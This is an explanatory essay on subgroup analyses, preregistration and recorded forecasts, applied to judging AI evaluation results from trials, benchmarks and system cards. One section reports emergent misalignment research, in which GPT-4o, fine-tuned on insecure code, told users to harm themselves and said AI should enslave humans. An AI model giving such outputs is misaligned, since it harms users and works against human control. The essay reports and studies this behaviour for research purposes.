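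Five retested claims are too few to estimate how many of the supported claims were false, and tests of subgroup differences often miss real ones. Suppose half of the supported claims were true and each of the five got one retest with a 50% chance of detecting a true difference. All five retests would still fail about 24% of the time. The finding that nobody had retested the other 41 claims is more reliable.

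"Statistical support" here means a significant interaction test, which checks whether the treatment's effect differs between groups. Many researchers check only whether the effect is significant within one group. Similarly, the geometry reviewer would need to check whether geometry improved more than everything else. Suppose the new version also rose from 50% to 58% on 400 other questions. Geometry's 20-point gain is then only 12 points larger than the gain on those questions. If the two versions answered separately drawn questions, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −19 to +43 points, so the chart gives almost no reason to single out geometry.

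A larger survey of cancer research, *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024), found similar weaknesses. It covered 379 phase 3 trials with 331,653 patients. Researchers in those trials tested 4,148 subgroup effects, and only one trial adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers in 55 trials made a total of 101 claims that the treatment worked differently in different groups.

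Sherry and colleagues used a standard checklist called ICEMAN to rate the credibility of the claims. They rated 93% low or very low, 7% moderate and none high. Interaction tests suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation for only 5 of the 101 claims. If none of the 4,148 effects had been real, a 5% false-alarm rate would still have produced about 207 significant results, roughly twice the number of claims, so the existence of 101 claims is not evidence that any of them was true.

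Many of the claimed subgroup differences didn't stand out on the trials' own charts. One visual rule is that a subgroup deserves attention only if its 95% interval excludes the overall effect. Only 27 of the 55 trials that claimed a difference had a chart showing such a subgroup. In 17% of all the trials with subgroup charts, readers couldn't apply the rule because the chart omitted the overall effect. A dashboard with an interval on each bar and a line at the average gain would let a reviewer apply the same rule.

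Acting on subgroup claims can be expensive. The ARTIST trial compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus radiation after surgery for stomach cancer. It found no overall difference in disease-free survival, but patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes seemed to benefit from the added radiation. Researchers then ran a second trial, ARTIST 2, in patients of that kind and found no difference. Sherry and colleagues add that regulators have sometimes approved drugs based on subgroup results, even when these conflicted with the trial's overall result.

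### Why guidelines ask about direction

*Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* lists the ICEMAN questions, the first of which is whether researchers correctly predicted the direction of the subgroup difference. Sun, Ioannidis and Agoritsas, writing for doctors, also ask whether the claim was one of a few hypotheses made in advance "with direction specified". *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* gives similar advice to the reviewers who support a US panel on preventive medicine.

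A difference produced by chance is equally likely to go either way, so it matches the predicted direction half the time. Suppose that when a difference is real, experts predict its direction correctly 80% of the time. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds that the difference is real by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which raises a 50% chance to about 62%. An incorrect prediction multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which lowers a 50% chance to about 29%. In this example, an incorrect prediction changes the odds more than a correct one does.

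This works only if the researcher recorded the direction beforehand, because people can usually explain a result in either direction. Fischhoff's essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* gives the example of two patterns that stock analysts use to predict prices. One supposedly shows "resistance" to a price rise and the other "support" for one, but the two charts looked essentially the same until the price finally moved. Similarly, after a flat stretch on an AI scaling plot, people can say that the method had reached its limit if the next model does badly, or that a breakthrough had been building up if it does well.

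Predicting that geometry will improve is also a weak test if the reviewer expects the new version to improve at nearly everything. A prediction like this would come true for most subgroups whether or not the reviewer understood what had changed. Predicting that geometry will improve by more than the average tests that understanding better, and it corresponds to the interaction test.

Medical researchers seldom make such predictions. In the cancer survey, they had definitely predicted the direction for 1 of the 101 claims and probably for 6 others. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials* describes 43 chronic disease trials that reported subgroup analyses. The researchers had stated a hypothesis in advance in 7 of them, but never its direction. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, calls planned analyses "much more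 reliable" than those suggested by the data. The logic is sound, but these surveys include too few recorded directions to show how much more often the predicted differences turn out to be real.

### Combining experts' forecasts with a noisy trial

*Bayesian Impact Evaluation with Informative Priors* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager, 2023) combines numerical forecasts with the results of a trial, whereas most preregistered studies use the hypothesis only to decide what to test. The Colombian government wanted to help companies export more by giving them about 190 hours of management consulting. It tested the programme on 200 firms, randomly assigned to receive the consulting or not. The firms had between 2 and 750 workers, so the researchers expected noisy results.

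Before anyone could see an effect, 7 policymakers, 11 academics and managers from 10 of the firms forecast the difference the programme would make. Each person spread a set of stones over a grid of possible results, putting more stones on the results they thought more likely. The researchers pooled the forecasts within each group and calculated how much the data should change that group's beliefs.

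All three groups expected exports to rise, but the data showed no clear effect in 2019. How much the forecasts mattered depended on how precisely the trial measured each outcome.

The estimated effect on whether firms exported at all was fairly precise, at −0.5 percentage points with a 95% interval from −9 to +8. The typical academic forecast was a gain of 6 points, and the firms and policymakers expected more. When the researchers combined each group's forecast with the data, the resulting interval was almost the same as the one from the data alone, so even an optimistic policymaker should have given up most of their optimism.

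The forecasts narrowed the interval for the number of product and destination combinations that a firm exported. The data alone gave an interval from −1.9 to +1.9. Adding the firms' forecast gave −0.8 to +1.8, and adding the policymakers' forecast gave −0.03 to +2.1. But a narrower interval isn't necessarily more accurate. The policymakers' forecast also moved the interval upwards until it barely included zero, whereas the 2020 data showed a significant fall on the same measure.

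The data on the value of exports were so noisy that they hardly changed the forecasts. The combined estimate looked encouraging, but it came almost entirely from the forecasts. The same can happen with a small subgroup of questions in an AI evaluation. With 20 questions and a forecast of "50%, give or take five", more than four fifths of the combined estimate comes from the forecast. A reviewer who reports that estimate should give the forecast and the raw score beside it, so readers can see how little the test contributed.

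An overall index of exports fell significantly in 2020. Combining the index with the forecasts weakened the conclusion that the programme had done harm, but still showed that it had fallen short of expectations. That caution was reasonable if the forecasters knew something useful, but they had all been wrong in the same direction, so pooling their forecasts could not cancel the error.

The researchers also asked people to forecast what share of firms would accept the consulting. The typical forecasts were 58% from firms, 63% from academics and 73% from policymakers, but at least 83% of firms accepted. Low participation therefore couldn't explain the disappointing exports, so the researchers looked at the consulting itself, which had improved general management but not exporting practices. People reviewing AI evaluations could likewise forecast an intermediate step, such as how many tasks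 a model will finish within its time limit, to help locate the cause of a surprising score.

### The forecast, the plan and the promise to publish

The practices in these comparisons combined different commitments, as the table shows.

| Practice | What researchers fixed in advance | Publication promised in advance | Difference from the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered heart trials | Main outcome | No | 8% found a benefit, compared with 57% |
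| Registered reports in psychology | Hypothesis and detailed plan | Yes | 44% positive, compared with 96% |
| Preregistration in economics, with or without a plan | Varied | No | No meaningful difference in test statistics |
| Preregistration in economics with a complete plan | Detailed plan | No | Significantly less p-hacking |

The evidence best supports fixing a plan in advance. Economists who registered a complete plan showed less p-hacking, even without a promise of publication, but registration alone made no visible difference. The share of positive results also fell sharply in the heart trials, where registration required naming the main outcome but not forecasting the size of the effect. Publication bias is unlikely to explain that fall, because almost all trials of that size get published whatever they find.

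The promise to publish keeps negative results from disappearing. This helps someone reading a whole literature, but it doesn't make any particular positive result more likely to be true. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to report every subgroup, including those that show no effect, so that readers can count the comparisons themselves.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the forecast. The best evidence that a forecast helps on its own is still the 2023 scatterplot experiment, in which participants had no plan to follow. Elsewhere, forecasts have been useful when researchers decided in advance how to use them. In Colombia, for example, researchers had filed both the forecasts and the method for combining them with the data. A reviewer who writes "geometry 50%, give or take 10" could do the same by adding a rule for using the forecast. Under that rule, geometry would count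 as a finding only if it improved by more than the average gain and did so again on fresh questions.

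## Forecasts recorded before AI evaluation results

Several groups have recorded forecasts of AI test results before anyone knew them, much as the Colombian researchers did with exports. Their records show how accurate people's priors about AI are. But none of these groups compared forecasters with similar people who saw the same results without forecasting, so we can't tell from the records whether writing down a forecast changed how anyone read the results.

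### Seventy-seven forecasts of a laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks with minimal instructions. Active Site had registered the main outcome in advance. It was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot copy itself.

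Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rates with and without AI (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI (5 of 76 people) and 5.2% with it (4 of 77).

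The forecast for the group without AI may have been close. If the true success rate was 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among the 76 people would be about 9%. But if the true rate with AI was 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. A forecast that far off would have improved on the trial's raw result only if the forecaster had stated an uncertainty of at least 15 points.

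Active Site's own expectations were further off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% to set the sample size. In doing so, they recorded a forecast of their own results, although that was not the purpose. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

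The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest away, at 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. However, none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was significant. The closest to significance was between the virologists and everyone else on the success rate with AI (40% against 20%, p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. The order is probably real, but everyone was predicting the same trial, so anyone who tends to give low numbers would have looked skilled.

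Whether the trial refuted the median forecast also depends on how the forecast is expressed, as a difference or as a ratio. An increase from 12% to 27% is a gain of 15 percentage points, which is outside the trial's 95% interval for the difference (roughly −9 to +6 points). But it is also a 2.25-fold increase, which is inside the interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62). A reviewer of AI evaluation charts should therefore write the forecast in the units they will use to judge the result.

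### How the forecasters reacted

Three months after the first survey, the researchers told the forecasters the results and asked them again about a wider risk. The forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

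The forecasters changed their predictions about the trial itself more than their estimates of outbreak risk. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, their median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7%, far below their original forecast of 27%. It is reasonable that their risk estimates changed less, since an outbreak depends on much more than whether beginners can finish three tasks in eight weeks. The small change in the median risk is therefore not evidence that they ignored the result.

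The forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk also moved closer together. By then they had seen both the results and each other's forecasts, so either could explain the change. No similar group of experts learned the results without making forecasts first, so we can't tell whether forecasting made people more or less willing to change their minds.

Survey respondents also estimated the outbreak risk under different possible results. The median estimate was 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded at the core tasks, and 0.3% if only 5% did. Reviewers of AI evaluations could likewise write down, before they see a score, what they would conclude from a high one and from a low one. This would make it harder for them to explain away an unwelcome score.

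### The main outcome and the smaller steps

Although the trial found no benefit on its main outcome, most of the smaller comparisons favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, which included a warm-up exercise and an extra task as well as the core three. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts 16 of 17 steps.)

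Chance would put the AI group ahead on at least 21 of the 22 steps about once in 180,000 tries if the steps were independent, but they are far from independent. Each task is a sequence, so a group that gets more people through the first step tends to stay ahead on the next, and the same people attempted all the tasks. Even if the five tasks were independent, chance alone would put the AI group ahead on at least four of them 19% of the time. An AI dashboard can mislead in the same way when 20 bars for related skills rise together because the model answered one batch of questions well.

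The best individual result was for growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.025). If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, they could have reported that AI significantly helps beginners grow human cells.

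Some of these smaller benefits may well be real. The researchers combined the tasks in a hierarchical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 86% probability that AI helped at least a little. But they describe the analysis as post hoc, because they chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded. The result is a reason to run a larger trial, and it suggests that any benefit from mid-2025 models was modest.

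### When readers expect the effect

Most of the forecasters expected AI to help, but the trial's results contradicted them. Their expectations would have been more likely to mislead them if the trial had produced a false positive. If AI made no difference and the true success rate was 6% in both groups, the AI group would still have at least six more successes than the other group in about 3% of trials, for example 10 of 77 against 4 of 76.

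On its own, that result would be inconclusive, with a gain of about 8 points and a 95% interval from −1 to +17. Suppose a reader had forecast a gain of 15 points, give or take 10. Averaging the forecast with the data gives a gain of about 9 points and an interval from +1 to +17, which excludes zero. The reader would have mistaken luck for a finding despite following the rules of probability correctly, and would have felt that the trial confirmed what they already believed.

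Recording a prediction therefore protects people from false discoveries mainly when they expect little or no effect. For half the questions in the 2023 scatterplot experiment, the crowd expected no relationship, and the experiment was designed so that this expectation was correct. Reviewers of AI evaluations often expect an improvement, because developers build new models to be better. Recording that forecast can make a spurious improvement more convincing to them.

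In the laboratory trial, registering the main outcome protected against false discoveries better than recording forecasts did. If the researchers had recorded only the forecasts, an enthusiastic reader could have presented the 21 favourable steps as the predicted benefit. The registration showed that those steps were not the main test.

### Software developers who expected to be faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of AI coding tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI.

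On average, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. The researchers also surveyed 34 economists, who forecast a 39% reduction, and 54 machine learning experts, who forecast 38%. Both groups were paid more for accurate answers. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers' predicted time for each task correlated fairly well with the actual time (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could therefore tell which tasks would be long, even though they misjudged whether AI would shorten them. A reviewer of AI evaluations may likewise be good at predicting which subgroups are hard for a model but bad at predicting which ones have improved, and only the second skill helps to identify real changes.

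After the study, the developers estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%, almost the same as their original forecast, when it had actually slowed them down. They had forecast and recorded the time for every task, but no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so noticing the slowdown would have required comparing averages across many tasks. This suggests that a forecast does little good unless someone checks it against the right comparison. The study doesn't show that forecasting was useless, because every developer made forecasts and there was no group without them to compare.

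The surprising result led Becker and colleagues to examine 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, such as the size of the projects, and warned that the trial was too small to test so many subsets of the data reliably. Looking for mistakes was sensible, but they might have searched less thoroughly if they had found a 24% speedup.

METR (2026) then tried to update the estimate with newer tools. From August 2025, it collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The 10 who had taken part in the first study were 18% faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 18% estimate was close to what the developers had originally forecast. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

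METR considers these figures unreliable because people's expectations affected which data it could collect. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup was larger. Expectations could also skew the data if AI reviewers retested only the subgroups where they expected to find a change.

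Results from one survey are a hint that a well-publicised forecasting error can change how people judge later evidence. When METR (2026) surveyed people about the value of AI at work, its own staff reported the smallest increases of any group. METR suspects this was because they remembered the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured. But METR's staff differ from other people in many ways, and lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

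### A real effect that researchers did not expect

Forecasts can also fail when people expect no effect and one occurs. In work on what is now called emergent misalignment, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on code with security flaws. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* gives the examples of telling users to harm themselves and saying that AI should enslave humans.

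Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results, and those researchers did not expect what the team had found. Owain Evans, a team member, called the survey "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI risk. Evans also knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

After publication, people on Twitter replied that the result was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who thought it fairly straightforward that harmful training in one area would spread to others. Evans answered by pointing to the survey. These replies are examples of the hindsight bias that Fischhoff described, and the survey's record of earlier forecasts made it possible to challenge them. But the critics had not necessarily taken part in the survey, so it could not show that any particular critic was wrong about their own past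 beliefs. That would require a forecast recorded by that critic before the result was known.

A reviewer who shared the common expectation might have dismissed the first signs of this behaviour as noise. Suppose they thought there was a 5% chance that training on insecure code would have such broad effects, and they used a test that detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. After one positive result, the probability of a real effect is about 46%. After a second, independent positive result, it is 93%. A reviewer who doubts the effect therefore has good reason to repeat the test instead of dismissing the first result.

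Forecasts about a behaviour like this one are also hard to score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on which AI judge grades the answers and on the threshold for counting an answer as bad. Two models can also have nearly the same overall rate but misbehave in different ways. A reviewer's prediction of "no broad misalignment" could be right under one judge and wrong under another, so the forecast has to name the judge, the threshold and the behaviour.

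### Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People have been better at forecasting benchmark scores. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. It received 421 replies between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Most respondents found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media, and half expected AI to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

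Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. The table includes them alongside the two trials and the emergent misalignment survey.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices completing core laboratory tasks without AI | 12% | 6.6% | Too high |
| Novices completing core laboratory tasks with AI | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
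| Change in developers' task time with AI (developers' own forecast) | 24% shorter | 19% longer | Too favourable to AI |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code | Not expected | Occurred | Missed a real effect |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
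| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. Assuming that scores would stay at their January 2025 levels would have been off by about 30. An error of 10 points about equals the sampling error of a 20-question subgroup, so a forecast this good would be well worth averaging with such a score. A single reviewer will usually do worse than the median of several hundred people. But the reviewer's task should be easier than forecasting a year ahead, because the model already exists and the reviewer often knows how its predecessor scored.

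The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For each benchmark, about 130 to 150 people gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges did. The forecasters did much better in this respect than the overconfident chart readers in *Trust Your Gut*. But people who volunteer a range may be more careful than others, and five benchmarks in one year are a small test. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

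While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so people who answered later were closer but overreacted slightly. Each forecast had a time stamp, which made this comparison possible. Reviewers also need time stamps so that they can separate forecasts made before and after such news.

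Even a forecast of a percentage on a well-known benchmark can be hard to score, because some of the error may come from changes in the test or in who runs it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after the forecasts were made. For FrontierMath, the 25% starting figure came from OpenAI's testing, but Epoch AI measured the final result. Epoch AI's earlier tests of o3 had produced a best score of about 19%.

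The forecasts in the table were wrong in both directions, even on the same subject, so a simple correction such as "always expect less" would not work. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected too much from AI. The rating was OpenAI's judgment of what its models could do, while the trial counted how many beginners finished the work.

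Superforecasters expected less from AI than specialists did in both the laboratory trial and an earlier tournament. This made them more accurate than specialists in the trial but less accurate in the tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems did better than expected on all three language benchmarks in the tournament. Specialists had given the actual outcomes probabilities between 21% and 44%, while superforecasters had given them between 7% and 20%.

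Confident general views about AI did not help forecasters much either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the AI 2027 scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to a second survey, whose year-end questions cannot be scored until the year is over. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR wrote that January 14 predictions about software already seemed much too conservative a month later. The same forecaster's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) used a format that reviewers could copy. For each of five areas, it named an easier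 task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began on April 20, 2026. It asked how long the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability would be at the end of the year, measured by the time they take a human expert. The best model at the time of the survey's launch could complete 1.5-hour tasks. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark, so later respondents could have known more than earlier ones.

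### Forecasts made by language models

A reviewer who needs to predict results for 200 subgroups could ask a language model to make the predictions. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 2,290 results from published papers and described each test without giving its name or any scores. They then asked various models to predict each score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the description alone.

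Predictions by OpenAI's GPT-5 were off by 14.6 points on average for papers published in 2025, compared with 23.0 for guessing the overall average every time. Most of the other models did little better than that guess. For the predictions in which GPT-5 was most confident, the average error was 9.9 points.

They also gave 140 of the descriptions to six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in the field, who each predicted the results for 20. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average and 13.6 for GPT-5. This is weak evidence about what experts can do, because there were only seven of them and they had no training in forecasting. It does suggest that reviewers who have only a description of a new test have little reason to trust their own predictions.

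Tests like this can be unfair if the model has already seen the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims that language models match superforecasters, because most of those claims rest on questions whose answers were already known. Park and colleagues had the same problem when they let GPT-5 use its built-in web search, which made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. So they also ran a live test on 79 results from papers that had just appeared, before search engines could index them, and excluded predictions where the model had found the paper. GPT-5 was off by 14.0 points on average.

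With an error of that size, a forecast typically misses by around 18 points. Averaging it with a 20-question score would reduce the typical error only from about 11 points to 9.5, a smaller gain than Kawano and colleagues got from the records of earlier models. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may forecast better. But a reviewer who uses a software forecast doesn't have to think about what they expect, and that thinking may have been part of what helped people in the scatterplot experiment.

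### Grading the forecasters and registering the experiments

A regulator could also use forecasts to judge the developer rather than to interpret the results, as in the prediction evaluations that Alan Chan proposed for GovAI. The developer first sees the results of one set of tests on its model. The regulator then describes a second set, which covers the same kind of task more broadly, and the developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each new test. A developer that predicts badly probably doesn't understand how its model will behave in new situations.

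Chan suggests that accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions would be a bad sign. That benchmark is useful only if the model passes about half the tests. If it passes 90% of them, a developer who always answers "yes" will score 90% without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a better standard, comparing the developer with independent people who know only basic facts about the model. A language model's forecasts could also serve as the baseline. The number of tests also matters because someone guessing at random has a 10% chance of getting at least 30 of 50 right.

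Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth the trouble. A developer that doubts its tests could simply run more of them, and if those also suggest that the model is safe, it may not matter that some results were surprising. If all developers are equally bad at predicting models, the scores will not separate careful developers from careless ones. Penalties could also distort the forecasts. A regulator would worry more about developers that underestimate dangerous abilities, but if it punished only that mistake, developers would learn to overestimate them. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

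These objections are weaker when reviewers track their accuracy privately. A reviewer who has recorded 50 forecasts can calculate their typical error and use it as the margin of error for the next forecast. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, calls preregistered predictions "a very useful reference point" for interpreting its results.

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* discusses a public registry linked to a journal, much like registered reports in psychology. The registry could reduce publication bias and keep researchers from repeating ideas that have already failed.

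Its author ends up doubting the idea. A failed experiment reveals little if the researchers did it badly, so each one would need a competent reviewer, whose time may be better spent on other work. Companies would keep some of their work private. Dangerous research is a particular problem because publishing it could help people who would misuse it, while omitting it could leave an obvious gap that points them to it. The author thinks cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results, could bring some of the benefit.

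## Small subgroups and pressure to report in AI capability reports

Developers publish dozens of results at once when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it.) One chapter lists about 35 capability benchmarks, at least eight of them on software. Other chapters cover hacking, biology, harmful requests, honesty and the model's own welfare.

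Anthropic reports that the new model beat its predecessors on most of the benchmarks, so the claim that it improved at one particular thing is riskier than the claim that it improved overall. If two models were equally good at everything, 35 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 83% of the time.

In the card's summary, Anthropic names the areas with the largest gains, such as computer use and scientific work in a command-line terminal. The largest gains in a long list are usually partly due to chance. Suppose the true gain was exactly 5 points on all 35 benchmarks, and the chance error in each measured gain was typically 4.5 points. The largest measured gain would then average between 14 and 15 points. A reviewer who had forecast 5 points everywhere would have reason to doubt that gain, but so would a reviewer with no forecast who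 looked at the error bars and counted the benchmarks.

### Small samples and thresholds

Tests with human participants can have very small samples. Anthropic's card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, describes an exercise in which people used the model on hard scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card, quotes the results. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in a scenario about rare earths.

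The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, runs from 57% to 93% for the first result and from 64% to 97% for the second. The results differ by only one participant, which is too little evidence to conclude that the model helps more with rare earths. The participants were also guessing how they would have done without the model. The software developers in METR's trial guessed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but it had slowed them down.

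Anthropic had defined the relevant danger threshold beforehand, but without a number. A model crosses it by functionally replacing the rare experts whom someone would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, but complained that readers can't tell what number would have counted as crossing. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Worried and relaxed readers can each cite the result that fits what they already expected.

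Even a numerical threshold leaves room for interpretation. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that strong models score alike) and used simulated targets instead of people. Both objections are reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed the score. However, the simulated targets were a known limitation before the test began. If the evaluators had written down in advance which results would count as inconclusive, readers could be sure that Anthropic would have raised the same objections to a reassuring score.

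OpenAI has written its thresholds into its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. In a post before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of the framework's conditions for that level. OpenAI (2026) reported in the system card that Astra was its first model to do so. The thresholds work more like a preregistered plan than a forecast, since OpenAI didn't have to predict the result.

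The tests can still change. On September 22, OpenAI added a note that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A reviewer who had forecast scores on the old versions would need to know which version each result came from.

### How much scores vary by chance

The table gives typical chance errors in percentage points for a model that answers half the questions correctly. The last two columns assume that both models answer the same questions and that a fifth of the answers change, half of them for the better.

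| Questions | One score | Difference, separate questions | Difference, same questions | Largest gain among 40 unchanged subgroups, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 22 | 14 | 31 |
| 20 | 11 | 16 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Using the same questions for both scores reduces the error in the comparison because an unusually hard set lowers both. The benefit shrinks as more answers change. If half of them changed, the comparison would be no more precise than one with separate questions.

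The last column matters most to someone scanning a dashboard. With 40 subgroups of 20 questions each, a reviewer should expect the tallest bar to show a gain of about 22 points even when nothing has changed, which is more than the 20-point rise in the geometry score in the opening example.

Rerunning the questions may help less than people hope. The evaluation organisation METR runs each of its software tasks six times. METR's explanation of its method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success was spread evenly across the mixed third, unlimited reruns would remove only 22% of the variance. The standard error of a score on 20 such tasks would fall from about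 11 points to 10, and METR would need different tasks to reduce it further.

### METR's time horizon chart

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's scaling plot "the most famous chart in AI". The plot shows the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

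METR first pays experts to do the tasks and times them, or estimates the time where it has no reliable human result. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, which equals h·(1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour. Under the fitted curve, the model therefore fails about one in five tasks that take a person about an hour.

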